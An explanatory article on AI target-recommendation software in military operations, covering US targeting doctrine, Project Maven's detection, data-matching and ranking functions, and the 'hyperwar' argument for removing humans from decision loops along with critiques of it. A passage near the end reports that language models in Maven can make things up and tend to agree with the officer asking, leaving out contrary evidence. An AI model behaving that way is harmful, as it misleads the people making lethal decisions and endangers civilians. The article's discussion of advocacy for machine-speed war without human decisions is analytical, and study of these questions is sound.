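# AI target-recommendation systems in military operations and the idea of hyperwar

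## What is an AI target-recommendation system, and where does it fit in the decision to strike?

An AI target-recommendation system is software that sorts through surveillance data and proposes people, places or objects for an armed force to strike, while a person decides whether to approve each strike. Many also rank the targets and suggest which weapon to use. These systems are a type of decision-support system, which informs or advises on military decisions without carrying them out. The United States in Iran, both sides in Ukraine and Israel in Gaza have all reportedly used AI to help pick targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

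AI target-recommendation systems take over parts of a procedure that armed forces used to choose targets long before the software existed. It is hard to see what the software changes without knowing how people did that work.

### One target, from discovery to damage assessment

Suppose an enemy army stores rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town, with a school two streets away. The steps that follow come from US doctrine, mainly *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff targeting manual for all the US armed services.

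The work starts before anyone notices the warehouse, when a commander sets objectives, such as stopping rocket fire on a border district, and issues guidance on which kinds of target matter most. Analysts then study the enemy's rocket force as a system of launchers, supply trucks, roads, command posts and stores. Drone footage or an intercepted call leads them to the warehouse. They work out what it is and who uses it, and open an electronic folder with its images, coordinates, function and any legal concerns.

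Once the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse joins a list of candidates. The staff can ask the intelligence agencies for a second opinion, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against doing so for every target because it would swamp the agencies. A board then checks that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fire. After that, a subordinate command nominates the warehouse, which means formally proposing it for the target list. Planners merge the nominations from all the commands into one ranked draft. If the draft holds more targets than the force can strike in the period, they draw a line where they expect the aircraft and munitions to run out.

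The staff also keep a no-strike list of places and objects that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, dams and refugee camps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires staff to check every target against the latest version of the list before an attack. The check should confirm that the warehouse is not on the list and that the school is. The school could lose its protection and become a lawful target if the enemy moved the rockets into it. Normally only the regional commander or a delegate may change the school's status, but there are exceptions for urgent cases and for troops taking fire from the building.

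The no-strike list also does not exactly match what the law protects. Germany entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make clear that a site may be listed for reasons of policy, so attacking a listed site is not always a violation of the law. Omissions from the list are more dangerous, because a check against it will not reveal a school that nobody has recorded.

US analysts next estimate civilian harm by working through five questions. Has anyone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method of attack spare them and still achieve the objective? How many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure? Would that harm be excessive relative to the military gain, or high enough that a more senior commander has to decide? The images behind the estimate should be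 no more than 90 days old, although the commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. If the expected casualties exceed the operation's threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. These figures are only part of the decision, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders not to mistake them for "ground truth".

The answer depends on the weapon, so planners consider the two together. Specialists calculate which munition would destroy the warehouse, how many they need and how to set the fuze. A smaller bomb, or a different aiming point, may keep the blast away from the school.

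A military lawyer advises on the plan, though the commander decides. Three duties in the law of war carry most of the weight:

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at military objectives and at people who are fighting, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the harm they expect to cause to civilians and civilian property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
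- Precautions in attack: they must take feasible steps to verify the target and to limit civilian harm, and must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a lawful one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, holds that these rules cover every use of AI in war.

The commander normally receives a briefing that summarises the plan and the reasons for it, while the detail stays in the folders. The commander can approve the draft list, reject it or change it. Orders then go to an air unit, which plans the mission and confirms that the target is still what the folder describes. If the warehouse now shelters only displaced families, the crew must not bomb it. After a strike, analysts assess the damage, the munition's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again.

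Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for this sequence, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. To "fix" something is to identify it positively and locate it precisely enough to attack. The "target" step covers most of the work described above, including the no-strike check, the civilian-harm estimate, the choice of weapon and the approval.

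### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which a force studies and lists its targets in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the force finds during the operation, such as a rocket launcher that a drone operator spots on a road. The terms are common among US allies; the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14* (2022) dropped the older "planned" and "immediate" to match them.

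The two categories differ in when the target is discovered, and the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate them with "buildings" and "vehicles". Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile launcher if they know its habits, and a building can become an urgent target within an afternoon. Some targets belong partly to both categories. For example, analysts may watch a house for weeks and plan the attack in advance, but the force strikes only when a particular person walks in.

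A US air headquarters usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare the order for a single 24-hour period of strikes. It works on about five of these orders at once, with the oldest already under assessment and the newest still a set of objectives. A dynamic target may leave only minutes for the same steps, so people have to do them side by side, and one team in the operations centre does the checks that several staffs would otherwise spread over days. If an armed drone finds the target, its operators may carry out almost all the steps themselves, with a much shorter approval process.

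The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that when time is short, planners may think less about fuze settings and the direction of attack, and an aircraft may drop the bomb it is carrying even if another would suit the target better. Both raise the risk of a failed attack and of harm to civilians or friendly troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standard of diligence for deliberate and dynamic targeting, but they accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before they strike it.

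Commanders can save some time by making some decisions beforehand, such as which targets justify haste and how much risk to accept. They can also move information faster, and in 2018 the Joint Chiefs already considered automation "even more critical" for dynamic targets than for planned ones.

The theory behind the wish for speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a contest between opponents who each repeat a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Orienting means interpreting observations in light of experience and expectations. The faster side keeps changing the situation while the slower side is still reacting to it, so the slower side's decisions come too late. The kill chain is one such loop, in which the assessment of one strike informs the search for the next target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Iran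 war, expressed a similar idea when he credited AI tools with "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", in a statement that Chatham House quotes. In 2017, John Allen and Amir Husain redefined "hyperwar" as conflict in which human decisions are almost absent from the loop, so that it runs at machine speed.

### Display, recommendation and autonomous attack

A target-recommendation system proposes a particular building, vehicle or person as a target. Software that only displays data shows drone video, radar tracks and the positions of friendly units on a map, and people look for targets themselves. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

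Autonomous weapons are already used against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision (ICRC, 2026). Armed forces use decision-support systems mostly at an earlier stage, before the use of force, to plan attacks, choose targets and evaluate the effects, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that both technologies raise questions of human oversight, legal compliance and accountability, but that decision-support systems also raise issues that the international talks on autonomous weapons have left out or barely explored. Rules written for autonomous weapons may not cover decision-support systems, because these systems do not fire weapons themselves.

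In practice, the line between displaying information and recommending a target is blurry, because the same software can do both. The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled targeting software. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, it shows live video, draws a yellow box around objects that a vision model takes for potential targets, and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike them, after which a person orders the strike. Even the yellow box is a mild recommendation, because it draws the analyst's eye to one truck rather than the others.

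A recommendation system and an autonomous weapon might use identical recognition software. The difference is whether a person has to act between the model's label and the strike, which nobody can tell from looking at the model. If a model labels a vehicle "launcher", for example, it is part of a recommendation system when the label goes to an officer, and part of an autonomous weapon when the label goes straight to a missile's guidance.

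Computers were used in the kill chain before the present AI systems appeared. By 2018 US targeting staff were working with shared databases, electronic folders and programs that calculated the best pairing of weapon and target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff classed these tools as "decision support technology" and warned against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". AI gives software a much larger role at the start of the chain, in finding and identifying targets, where the older tools mostly stored and passed on what analysts had already worked out.

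### What "a human approves" can mean

A common shorthand classifies weapons by the human's role in an attack. A human is *in* the loop if a person must approve each attack. A human is *on* the loop if the machine attacks by itself and a person can only supervise and stop it, as can happen with a ship's defence against incoming missiles. A human is *out* of the loop if no person has any part in the attack. A target-recommendation system, by definition, keeps a human in the loop.

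That is also the official assurance. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Cooper said of the Iran war. But an officer can be in the loop and make the final decision in many different situations. One officer might open the folder on the warehouse, ask why the analysts believe there are rockets inside, notice that the images are two months old and send the file back for newer ones. Another might see coordinates, a label and a score on a screen, with no access to the evidence behind them and a minute to press a button before the next case comes up.

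Even without AI, a commander who approves a ranked list of targets after a briefing has not personally examined each one. The commander relies on the staff who found the building, questioned what it was, counted the houses around it and argued over the bomb. If software takes over much of that work, the commander still approves the target, but fewer people may have questioned it first. How many depends on procedure as much as on the technology. Chatham House distinguishes between what AI-enabled systems can do and the rules on how people use them. Two forces using the same program might have different rules, with one requiring two analysts to check the original images behind every recommendation and the other requiring none.

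People bear the legal responsibility in either case. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC argued that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and remain accountable for that determination. The second officer in the example has very little basis for that determination. Without the evidence, the officer can either accept the software's output that the warehouse holds rockets or refuse the strike.

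## What does "hyperwar" mean, and what did its authors predict?

The current definition of "hyperwar", as conflict with almost no human decisions in the OODA loop, comes from "On Hyperwar", a July 2017 article by John Allen and Amir Husain in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. Allen is a retired US Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Husain was the founder and chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition. "On Hyperwar" describes hyperwar as "not a new term", and it appeared before *Hyperwar*, a 2018 book by Husain and others that people often credit with the word.

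### Earlier meanings

Allen and Husain say that "hyperwar" was used in the Second World War to mean a global war fought in many theatres at once, but they give no source. Its later use in the US Air Force is better documented. Colonel John Warden, in a chapter of *The Future of Air Power in the Aftermath of the Gulf War* (1992), edited by Shultz and Pfaltzgraff, called the 1991 Gulf War the first example of "hyperwar". He meant a war in which stealth and precise weapons let the attacker hit all of an enemy's key points almost simultaneously. In the first minutes, stealth aircraft struck Iraqi air-defence and command centres while cruise missiles cut off the electricity. The coalition then destroyed nearly 50 bridges in four weeks with a few hundred sorties. Warden estimated that this would have taken 10,000 or more sorties with unguided bombs. Another Air Force colonel, Richard Szafranski,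 used the word in the title of his chapter in a later collection, *Battlefield of the Future*.

In Warden's hyperwar, people chose the targets and the speed came from the weapons. Allen and Husain kept the idea of many actions at once, but in their version the speed comes from machines making the decisions. The 2018 book collects essays on the operational, technical, ethical and professional sides of this idea, and repeats the article's claim that AI brings "a revolution in human affairs". In 2021, Allen and two co-authors used the word more loosely. "Hyperwar", a chapter in their *Future War and the Defence of Europe*, treats it as one of several threats, alongside hybrid and cyber war.

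### The argument of the 2017 article

Allen and Husain start their argument with the limits of human commanders, who can make only so many decisions in an hour, can attend to only so much at once, and decide badly when tired. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who ruled wrongly on appeals when their glucose was low.

They add that software does not tire and costs little to copy. A force with a program that can make a certain kind of decision can run it on any number of cheap computers, which would give the force an "infinite supply" of decisions, from single shots up to strategy. This argument is weaker than it looks, because copies of a program share its mistakes. A thousand officers would probably disagree about a decoy that may fool every copy of the program.

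A force that could make so many decisions could do many things at once. Generals have long tried to be stronger than the enemy at one place for long enough to win there, even if they are weaker overall. Their staffs have to find the place, work out how quickly the enemy could reinforce it, and get their own units there at the same time. Allen and Husain expect machines to coordinate this work almost instantly and then scatter the force before the enemy can respond. A small force that did this often enough could defeat a much larger one.

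Supply would also become simpler. Allen and Husain expect robots to need mainly energy and ammunition, not food or medical evacuation, so a larger share of the force could fight. They consider remotely piloted drones insufficient because the radio link adds a delay, the enemy can jam it, and the distant pilot still suffers the stress of war. Jamming is a reason to take the person out of the loop even when speed does not matter.

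Finally, training a human pilot takes years, and the skill is lost when the pilot dies. A force could copy a trained AI pilot into every aircraft it owns. It could also switch an aircraft from attacking air defences to fighting other aircraft by swapping one neural network for another. If the enemy shot down one of these aircraft, the force would lose only the hardware.

Allen and Husain conclude that people will supply "broad, high-level inputs" while machines plan, act and adapt, making thousands of individual decisions. Most of their examples are therefore autonomous weapons. A target-recommendation system does only part of what they describe. It takes over much of the observing and some of the orienting.

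### The two destroyers

The article illustrates its argument with two fictional attacks on a US guided-missile destroyer. In the first, dated 2 January 2018, hackers disable the ship's sensors and lock the crew out of its defences before a swarm of autonomous weapons arrives. The sailors have seconds or less for each decision and cannot keep up. Within minutes the ship is burning and flooding, and the wounded captain orders the crew to abandon it.

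The second attack takes place on 28 May 2027, against the fictional USS *Infinity*. This time an AI system defeats the cyber attack within microseconds, works out in under a second that a larger attack is coming, and warns the rest of the fleet. The ship automatically calls the crew to battle stations. The captain runs from the bridge to the combat information centre, puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks that the weapons are ready and launches the "antiswarm batteries" with a sweep of the hand. From then on, autonomous aircraft choose and fight their own targets. The weapons officer also releases the close-in guns. Three enemy weapons still get through and kill some of the crew, but the ship survives. Another AI system reroutes power and helps to control the damage.

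The captain's one large decision about force is to release the defences. He can do this only because his superiors, seeing a raised threat level, have already given him wide authority to engage attackers. He does not approve individual targets. His other decisions concern the ship and the crew, such as how to rebuild the chain of command after seeing which officers are dead. He later concludes that nearly every step that waited for a human had put the ship at risk.

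Allen and Husain wrote both endings, so the scenes illustrate their idea but are not evidence for it. They also picked a favourable case, because nobody in the story has to ask whether the objects racing towards the ship are weapons or whether there are civilians inside them. Such questions would have made a scene about the warehouse near a school much harder to write.

### Automate or lose

The stories are based on an argument about competition that extends Boyd's point about the faster loop. If one side speeds up by letting machines decide, the other must automate too or lose. Once both have automated, any remaining human steps are the slowest part of the loop, so both sides have a reason to remove those as well.

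The arithmetic supports this for some kinds of combat. If a missile travelling at one kilometre per second appears over the horizon 30 kilometres from a ship, the crew has about 30 seconds to respond. If an officer needs 20 of those seconds to understand the screen and approve a shot, there may be no time for a second shot if the first misses, and against ten missiles the officer cannot keep up.

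In a 2017 interview with the defence news site Fifth Domain, Husain said that too little human control too soon would endanger transparency and safety, while too much would leave the United States to "suffer at the hands of tight enemy OODA loops". He was more emphatic in *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021), arguing that if a force applied AI aggressively to every part of the loop, an enemy with a much slower loop would find it impossible to respond.

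Allen restated the idea that December in a talk to a US Department of Defense programme. According to the summary, *AI Will Change War* (2021), he defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advanced technologies. A side that moved quickly through the loop would reduce its opponent's loop to zero and cause a "moral collapse". If the United States lagged behind, it would decide and adapt more slowly, hit targets less accurately and be easier to surprise. "Zero" here describes the loser, who has no time left to respond, whereas in 2017 it described the winner, whose machines respond almost instantly. The 2021 definition also no longer includes the absence of human decisions, although according to the same summary, the time needed to complete the loop is expected to fall almost to nothing.

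Both men had a stake in the argument. Husain's company sold AI and had worked on air-combat software, and Allen sat on its board when the 2017 article appeared. Husain's 2021 recommendations included faster government funding for small, innovative companies. These interests are a reason to look closely at their evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

That evidence is weaker than the confident writing suggests. Husain claims that most of the scenarios in the 2018 book have already happened, citing the drone attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq and China's conversion of old fighter jets into drones. Both examples show the spread of uncrewed aircraft, but they don't show war without human decisions, because people can choose a fixed oil plant as a target weeks in advance and send drones to its coordinates. He also cites a 2020 contest in which AI beat a human pilot in simulated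 F-16 dogfights. This is better support because machines were making the decisions, but a dogfight has a clear goal, a visible opponent and nobody else in the sky.

### Uncertain facts and political time

How far does the competitive argument reach beyond dogfights and missile defence? It depends on what takes up the time.

In the warehouse example, analysts might need two days to establish that there are rockets inside, and a commander might then take ten minutes to give approval. Automating the approval would save less than one per cent of the total time. The analysts spend the two days waiting for another drone flight, a useful intercept or a truck that reveals what is stored there, and a faster approval would not bring these any sooner. But if software finds the same evidence in existing footage within ten minutes, the commander's ten minutes become half of the process. Recommendation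 systems can therefore create pressure to rush or drop human approval, even though their design assumes it.

Husain imagines an AI that divides the battlefield into a grid, compares the strength of the two sides in every cell, and moves forces to wherever a small advantage will do the most damage. No human staff could recalculate thousands of cells as they change. But the AI relies on sensors to identify what is in each cell, and the sensors can be wrong. If the enemy has parked inflatable tanks in a few hundred cells, the AI will quickly plan attacks on decoys.

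Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgement required is precise and fairly predictable. It does worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war, or where an adversary has tampered with them. The incoming missile meets these conditions well. The warehouse may not, and a search for insurgents who dress and travel like everyone else almost certainly does not. People also do badly with poor information, but they can wait when they are unsure, whereas the reasoning behind a faster loop equates waiting with losing.

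Politics also slows war down. A government waiting for an ally's consent gains little from being able to strike an hour sooner. Johnson lists questions that tactical speed cannot answer, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should seek peace. John Boyd himself thought that the loop takes longer at higher levels of an organisation, and that the fast rhythm of small units has to fit within the slower rhythm above them, or the force loses cohesion.

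Allen and Husain partly accept this. Husain told Fifth Domain that humans decide whether to start a war, and that a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts. They could also reply that politicians set the pace only if the war lasts long enough for them to meet, and that a navy that loses its ships in an afternoon has far fewer strategic choices left. Warden similarly thought that his version of hyperwar increased the reward for striking first. This is a serious reply for wars that open with a massive surprise attack, but it is much weaker for a campaign that goes on for months against an enemy who survives the first blow.

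### Is the OODA loop mainly about speed?

Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, has a more basic objection. He thinks the popular version of the loop, in which whoever cycles through the four steps fastest wins, leaves out most of what Boyd meant. Boyd's fuller version centres on orientation, which he described as a picture of the world shaped by heritage, culture, experience and unfolding events. Orientation affects what people notice, which options occur to them and how they carry out a decision.

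Two officers might watch the same video of trucks unloading at the warehouse at night, but only one knows that a relief agency moves its food after dark to avoid looters. They will probably decide differently, and going through the loop faster would only make the less informed officer reach the wrong decision sooner.

Johnson argues that AI lacks this kind of understanding. It finds patterns in past data, while war is full of new situations and opponents who change the rules on purpose. People can infer the most likely explanation from limited evidence and notice when their own plan no longer fits. He concludes that more automation makes human judgement more important at every level of command. He also thinks armed forces cannot solve the problem by confining AI to small tactical decisions, because these often have strategic effects.

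Johnson admits that the OODA loop is closer to a helpful analogy than to a tested theory, so Boyd's idea of "orient" cannot establish what machines can do. He was also writing in 2022 about "static, pre-defined, and isolated" algorithms. AI systems have since become far better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, so a flat claim that machines cannot interpret a new situation is harder to defend now. His point about missing knowledge holds up better. If nobody has recorded the relief agency's habits where the software can read them, a more capable model will lack that information too, although it might be better at prompting users for it.

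Michael Raska, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, makes the opposite case in *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). He opens with the critics' view, in words very close to Johnson's, then asks whether AI might make military decisions more accurate and adaptable as well as faster. Over the next two decades he expects "adaptive orientation", in which machine learning tracks the enemy's tactics and keeps updating its picture of the situation. If that works, machines could speed up orientation too.

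Raska's present-day example is Ukraine, where he says AI takes seconds to review drone footage that would take people hours, and passes what it finds to commanders. This is good evidence of faster observing but little evidence of faster orienting, since the commanders still have to make sense of what they receive, and the adaptive version remains a forecast. He also warns that a system might mistake civilians for a threat, that enemies will use decoys and false data, and that it is unclear who would be accountable for the result.

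For the fastest cases, such as intercepting hypersonic missiles, he expects machines to act on "pre-set protocols" without the usual human oversight. Whoever writes those protocols decides what counts as an attack and what the machine may do about it. Much of the human orientation therefore still happens, but it happens earlier and assumes the attack will look roughly as the planners imagined. The captain of the *Infinity* was in the same position, because his superiors had made the important judgement before the swarm appeared.

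### Faster war and absent humans

"Hyperwar" combines the predictions that war will speed up and that humans will leave the decision loop. Allen and Husain expect forces to gain speed by removing humans from the loop, but either prediction can come true without the other.

War can speed up while people still make the decisions. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 sped up its campaign with stealth aircraft and guided bombs. A good recommendation system might raise a force's tempo, meaning the number of targets it strikes in a given time, because officers no longer have to search through video. Weapons can also attack without human approval and be no faster for it. A naval mine may lie on the seabed for months before it explodes under a ship, and no person approves that attack. A drone that continues on its own after the enemy jams its radio link may be no faster than one flown by a pilot,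 but it still reaches the target.

The two predictions therefore need different evidence. Strike counts and the time between finding a target and hitting it help show whether war is getting faster, but not who decided to attack. That requires knowing whether a person approved each attack and what that person could see, question and refuse. If a force doubles its tempo while officers still examine the evidence for every target, that supports the prediction about speed but not the one about absent humans. The case is harder to classify when an officer is given only a label and a score, and has a minute to approve the attack. That officer is formally in the loop, but it is unclear whether such an approval counts as a human decision under Allen and Husain's definition, in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent".

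## How does software turn surveillance data into a recommended target?

The label and score on an officer's screen come from several programs that run one after another. One finds objects in images, another matches them with other intelligence, and others rank the results and suggest a weapon. The US military's Maven Smart System combines these functions. The Pentagon has demonstrated the system in public but keeps its budget secret. The project has also been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). Much of what outsiders know comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed hundreds of people for her book *Project Maven* (2026).

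### From drone footage to Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The analysts sometimes got through as little as 4 per cent of it, according to The Verge's interview with Manson, *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, wanted software to do the first search of the video for people and vehicles. He also had a larger plan for a digital map covered in white dots, where an officer could click on a dot to get its coordinates and everything known about the object there.

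Google supplied some of the early image-recognition models. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*), and Google decided not to renew its contract. Cukor then took the map idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir competed with other companies and built a prototype over about six months. The prototype became the Maven Smart System.

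The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020 and used it two years later to help Ukraine. On the busiest day of 2022, the corps passed 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians. The Americans called them "points of interest" because they did not want to appear to be choosing targets in a war they had not joined. US Central Command has since used the same phrase for what its AI tools produced in Iran.

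On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives Maven steadier funding and makes it a permanent part of the US military, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a Pentagon official who said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Many of them probably aren't involved in choosing targets, since the users include the command that runs military transport.

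### Detecting objects

An image detector learns from thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. It then draws boxes on new pictures and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the pixels match the label. The screen shows only the boxes that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real trucks.

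Video makes this harder because the detector scores each still frame separately. If the threshold is 0.60 and a truck scores 0.62, 0.58 and 0.61 in three successive frames, its box appears, vanishes and comes back. Maven's first models had this problem when the team sent them to Somalia in 2017. The boxes flickered and marked everything in view, and the drone analysts soon stopped using them, according to Manson in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The shape of the marker also mattered, because a solid blob over a person could hide a weapon on their shoulder, whereas an empty box would leave it visible.

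The early models also misidentified trees as people, rocks as buildings and a cloud as a school bus, according to Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were wrong even after operators had begun to find them useful. During one live raid, though, a model detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had noticed. An analyst can dismiss a mislabeled rock in a second, but may never look at the right bush without a prompt. A detector with many false alarms can therefore be useful for searching but a terrible basis for a strike.

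Image models have improved greatly since then, but they still work best on scenes that resemble their training images. In early 2022, models trained on deserts failed to recognise Russian tanks in the snow. The Americans gathered new satellite images of the tank columns heading for Kyiv and had the models retrained overnight, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes a similar case in which soldiers noticed that a model did worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. People could catch both failures because they can recognise a tank themselves.

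### Matching the data

An officer learns little from a single detection, such as a truck at certain coordinates at 14:20. To add context, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Such sources can include drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals, documents and social media posts. Many sensors use their own data formats, and analysts once carried printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

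Once everything is on one map, the software has to match records that refer to the same thing. In the warehouse example, suppose a drone's detector labels three trucks in the yard. An hour later, a radar satellite picks up large metal objects within 20 metres of the same spot. An intercepted call then places a phone that belongs to a rocket unit within 300 metres. The metal objects are probably the trucks, but the phone could be in any of several dozen buildings, including the school.

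Someone has to decide how close two records must be in space and time before the software links them. A strict limit can leave records about the same warehouse unconnected. If the limit is too loose, the software can attribute evidence about five different buildings to one warehouse, making it look very suspicious.

When software successfully matches records from different sources, it can reveal things nobody had noticed. Kraus recounts that in Afghanistan in 2011, Palantir's software combined such records and showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

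Agreement between sources is useful only if the sources are independent. If an analyst writes a note based on the drone detection, and the software treats the note and the detection as separate sources, it counts one observation twice. This double counting becomes harder to notice as software writes more of the reports. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced image models for Maven, now issues some intelligence products without any human handling. It labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense. Human readers can see the label, but a matching program won't take it into account unless its developers have written a rule for it.

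### Ranking targets and weapons

The next step is to decide which candidates deserve attention first. Maven helps by highlighting images for analysts and passing each case along the chain of command, as Probasco describes.

Public accounts of Maven explain little about how it scores targets. A simple ranking program might give a candidate points for a confident identification, each independent source, its place in the commander's priorities and how soon it is likely to move. People have to choose how much each factor counts. If they give urgency a lot of weight, a badly identified vehicle on a road could rank above a rocket store that analysts have studied for weeks. An officer who sees only the total cannot tell whether a target ranks high because the evidence is good or because the target may soon move.

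Claims about speed at this stage also need care. Probasco wrote in 2024 that army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* states that the software can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Even if it can, nominating that many targets is much easier than deciding well about each of them.

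Public accounts of how Maven chooses weapons are more detailed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process in March 2026. With a few clicks, he turned an object on the map into a detection. He then moved it into a targeting workflow and on to the options for striking it. According to Sandboxx, a function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender accounts for which munition suits the target, what each aircraft is carrying, how long it would take to arrive and where friendly forces are. The user can compare the options by time, distance and fuel.

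Suppose two jets could attack the warehouse, both flying at 900 kilometres an hour. The first is 60 kilometres away and carries a large bomb, and the second is 180 kilometres away and carries a small one. The first would arrive in four minutes and the second in twelve, so a ranking by time would favour the first. But the small bomb may be the only one that spares the school, and the warehouse will not move. A good recommendation would rank the second jet first, provided that somebody has included the school in the calculation.

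This part of the process is still more dependable than the search for targets, because an air force knows where its own aircraft are and how much fuel they have but does not know what is inside the warehouse.

A person then approves the strike. The 18th Airborne Corps used to have people at six steps between planning an attack and reporting the result. With Maven, people kept full control of only two of those steps, the decision to act and the action itself, Manson told The Verge. They could also supervise the automated data collection, and AI assisted with the assessments.

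### What language models add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Claude has since provided Maven's language functions, although the Pentagon moved to replace it in 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use it.

Language models speed up related work in Maven but do not find targets in its images, Manson says in Bateman and Manson. An officer can type a question such as "Which launchers in this valley moved after dark this week?" instead of setting filters on a map. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A model might find, for example, that the same trucks visit a warehouse the night before each rocket attack.

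Batir added that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of how this might work, an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed plans and proceeds with one in the same window. The demonstration showed features that Palantir was still planning, but CSIS considers it consistent with Batir's account.

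An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster, from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models had added a further fivefold gain, to as many as 5,000. These figures are one official's estimate and seem to describe the system's maximum capacity. According to the Pentagon figures in Harper, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran war, or about 340 a day. Something other than the software's top speed, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting, must have set the pace.

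Language models can also make things up, and they tend to agree with the person asking. If an officer asks why the warehouse is a rocket store, the model may gather evidence that it is one and leave out that a relief agency unloads food there at night. It would be safer to ask what the warehouse contains and how old the evidence is. Some developers have added instructions for the model to check its answer before giving it. Mistakes in a well-written paragraph are often harder to spot than a wrong box on a photograph, because an officer has to open the underlying reports to find them.

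### Recognising a launcher and identifying a fighter

A rocket launcher has a recognisable shape, so a picture of one contains evidence of what it is, although decoys and wrecks can fool a detector. A picture of a person contains no such evidence of whether they belong to an armed group.

Sandboxx writes that Maven's image models can tell friends, enemies and civilians apart, which is plausible for tanks and perhaps for soldiers in uniform. But a picture of an unarmed man in ordinary clothes does not show whether he belongs to an armed group. To infer that, software has to use other data, such as whom he phones, where he sleeps, whose car he travels in and which chat groups he has joined. Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender to make this kind of inference about people in Gaza. Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation, because a fighter's brother, doctor, landlord or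 taxi driver may share some of his contacts and visit the same addresses.

In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the NGA's director described the aim of the targeting mission as telling "combatants from non-combatants" and said that humans are needed to train the machine to get this right. To do so, they need examples with known answers, which engineers call "ground truth". For launchers, they can get these examples by photographing real ones, and can then test the detector by running it on new pictures and counting its mistakes.

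To train a model to predict membership of an armed group, developers usually have only a list of people whom intelligence analysts already believe to be fighters. A model trained and tested on that list might score 95 per cent, which would mean only that it agrees with the analysts 95 per cent of the time. If the analysts tended to mistake relatives for fighters, the model would probably do the same, and the test would count those errors as correct answers.

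It is also unclear who should count as a member. The list might include a cook, a man who left the group two years ago, a teenager who once carried a message, or a clerk in a ministry that the group runs. Analysts who knew everything about these people could still disagree about which of them are members.

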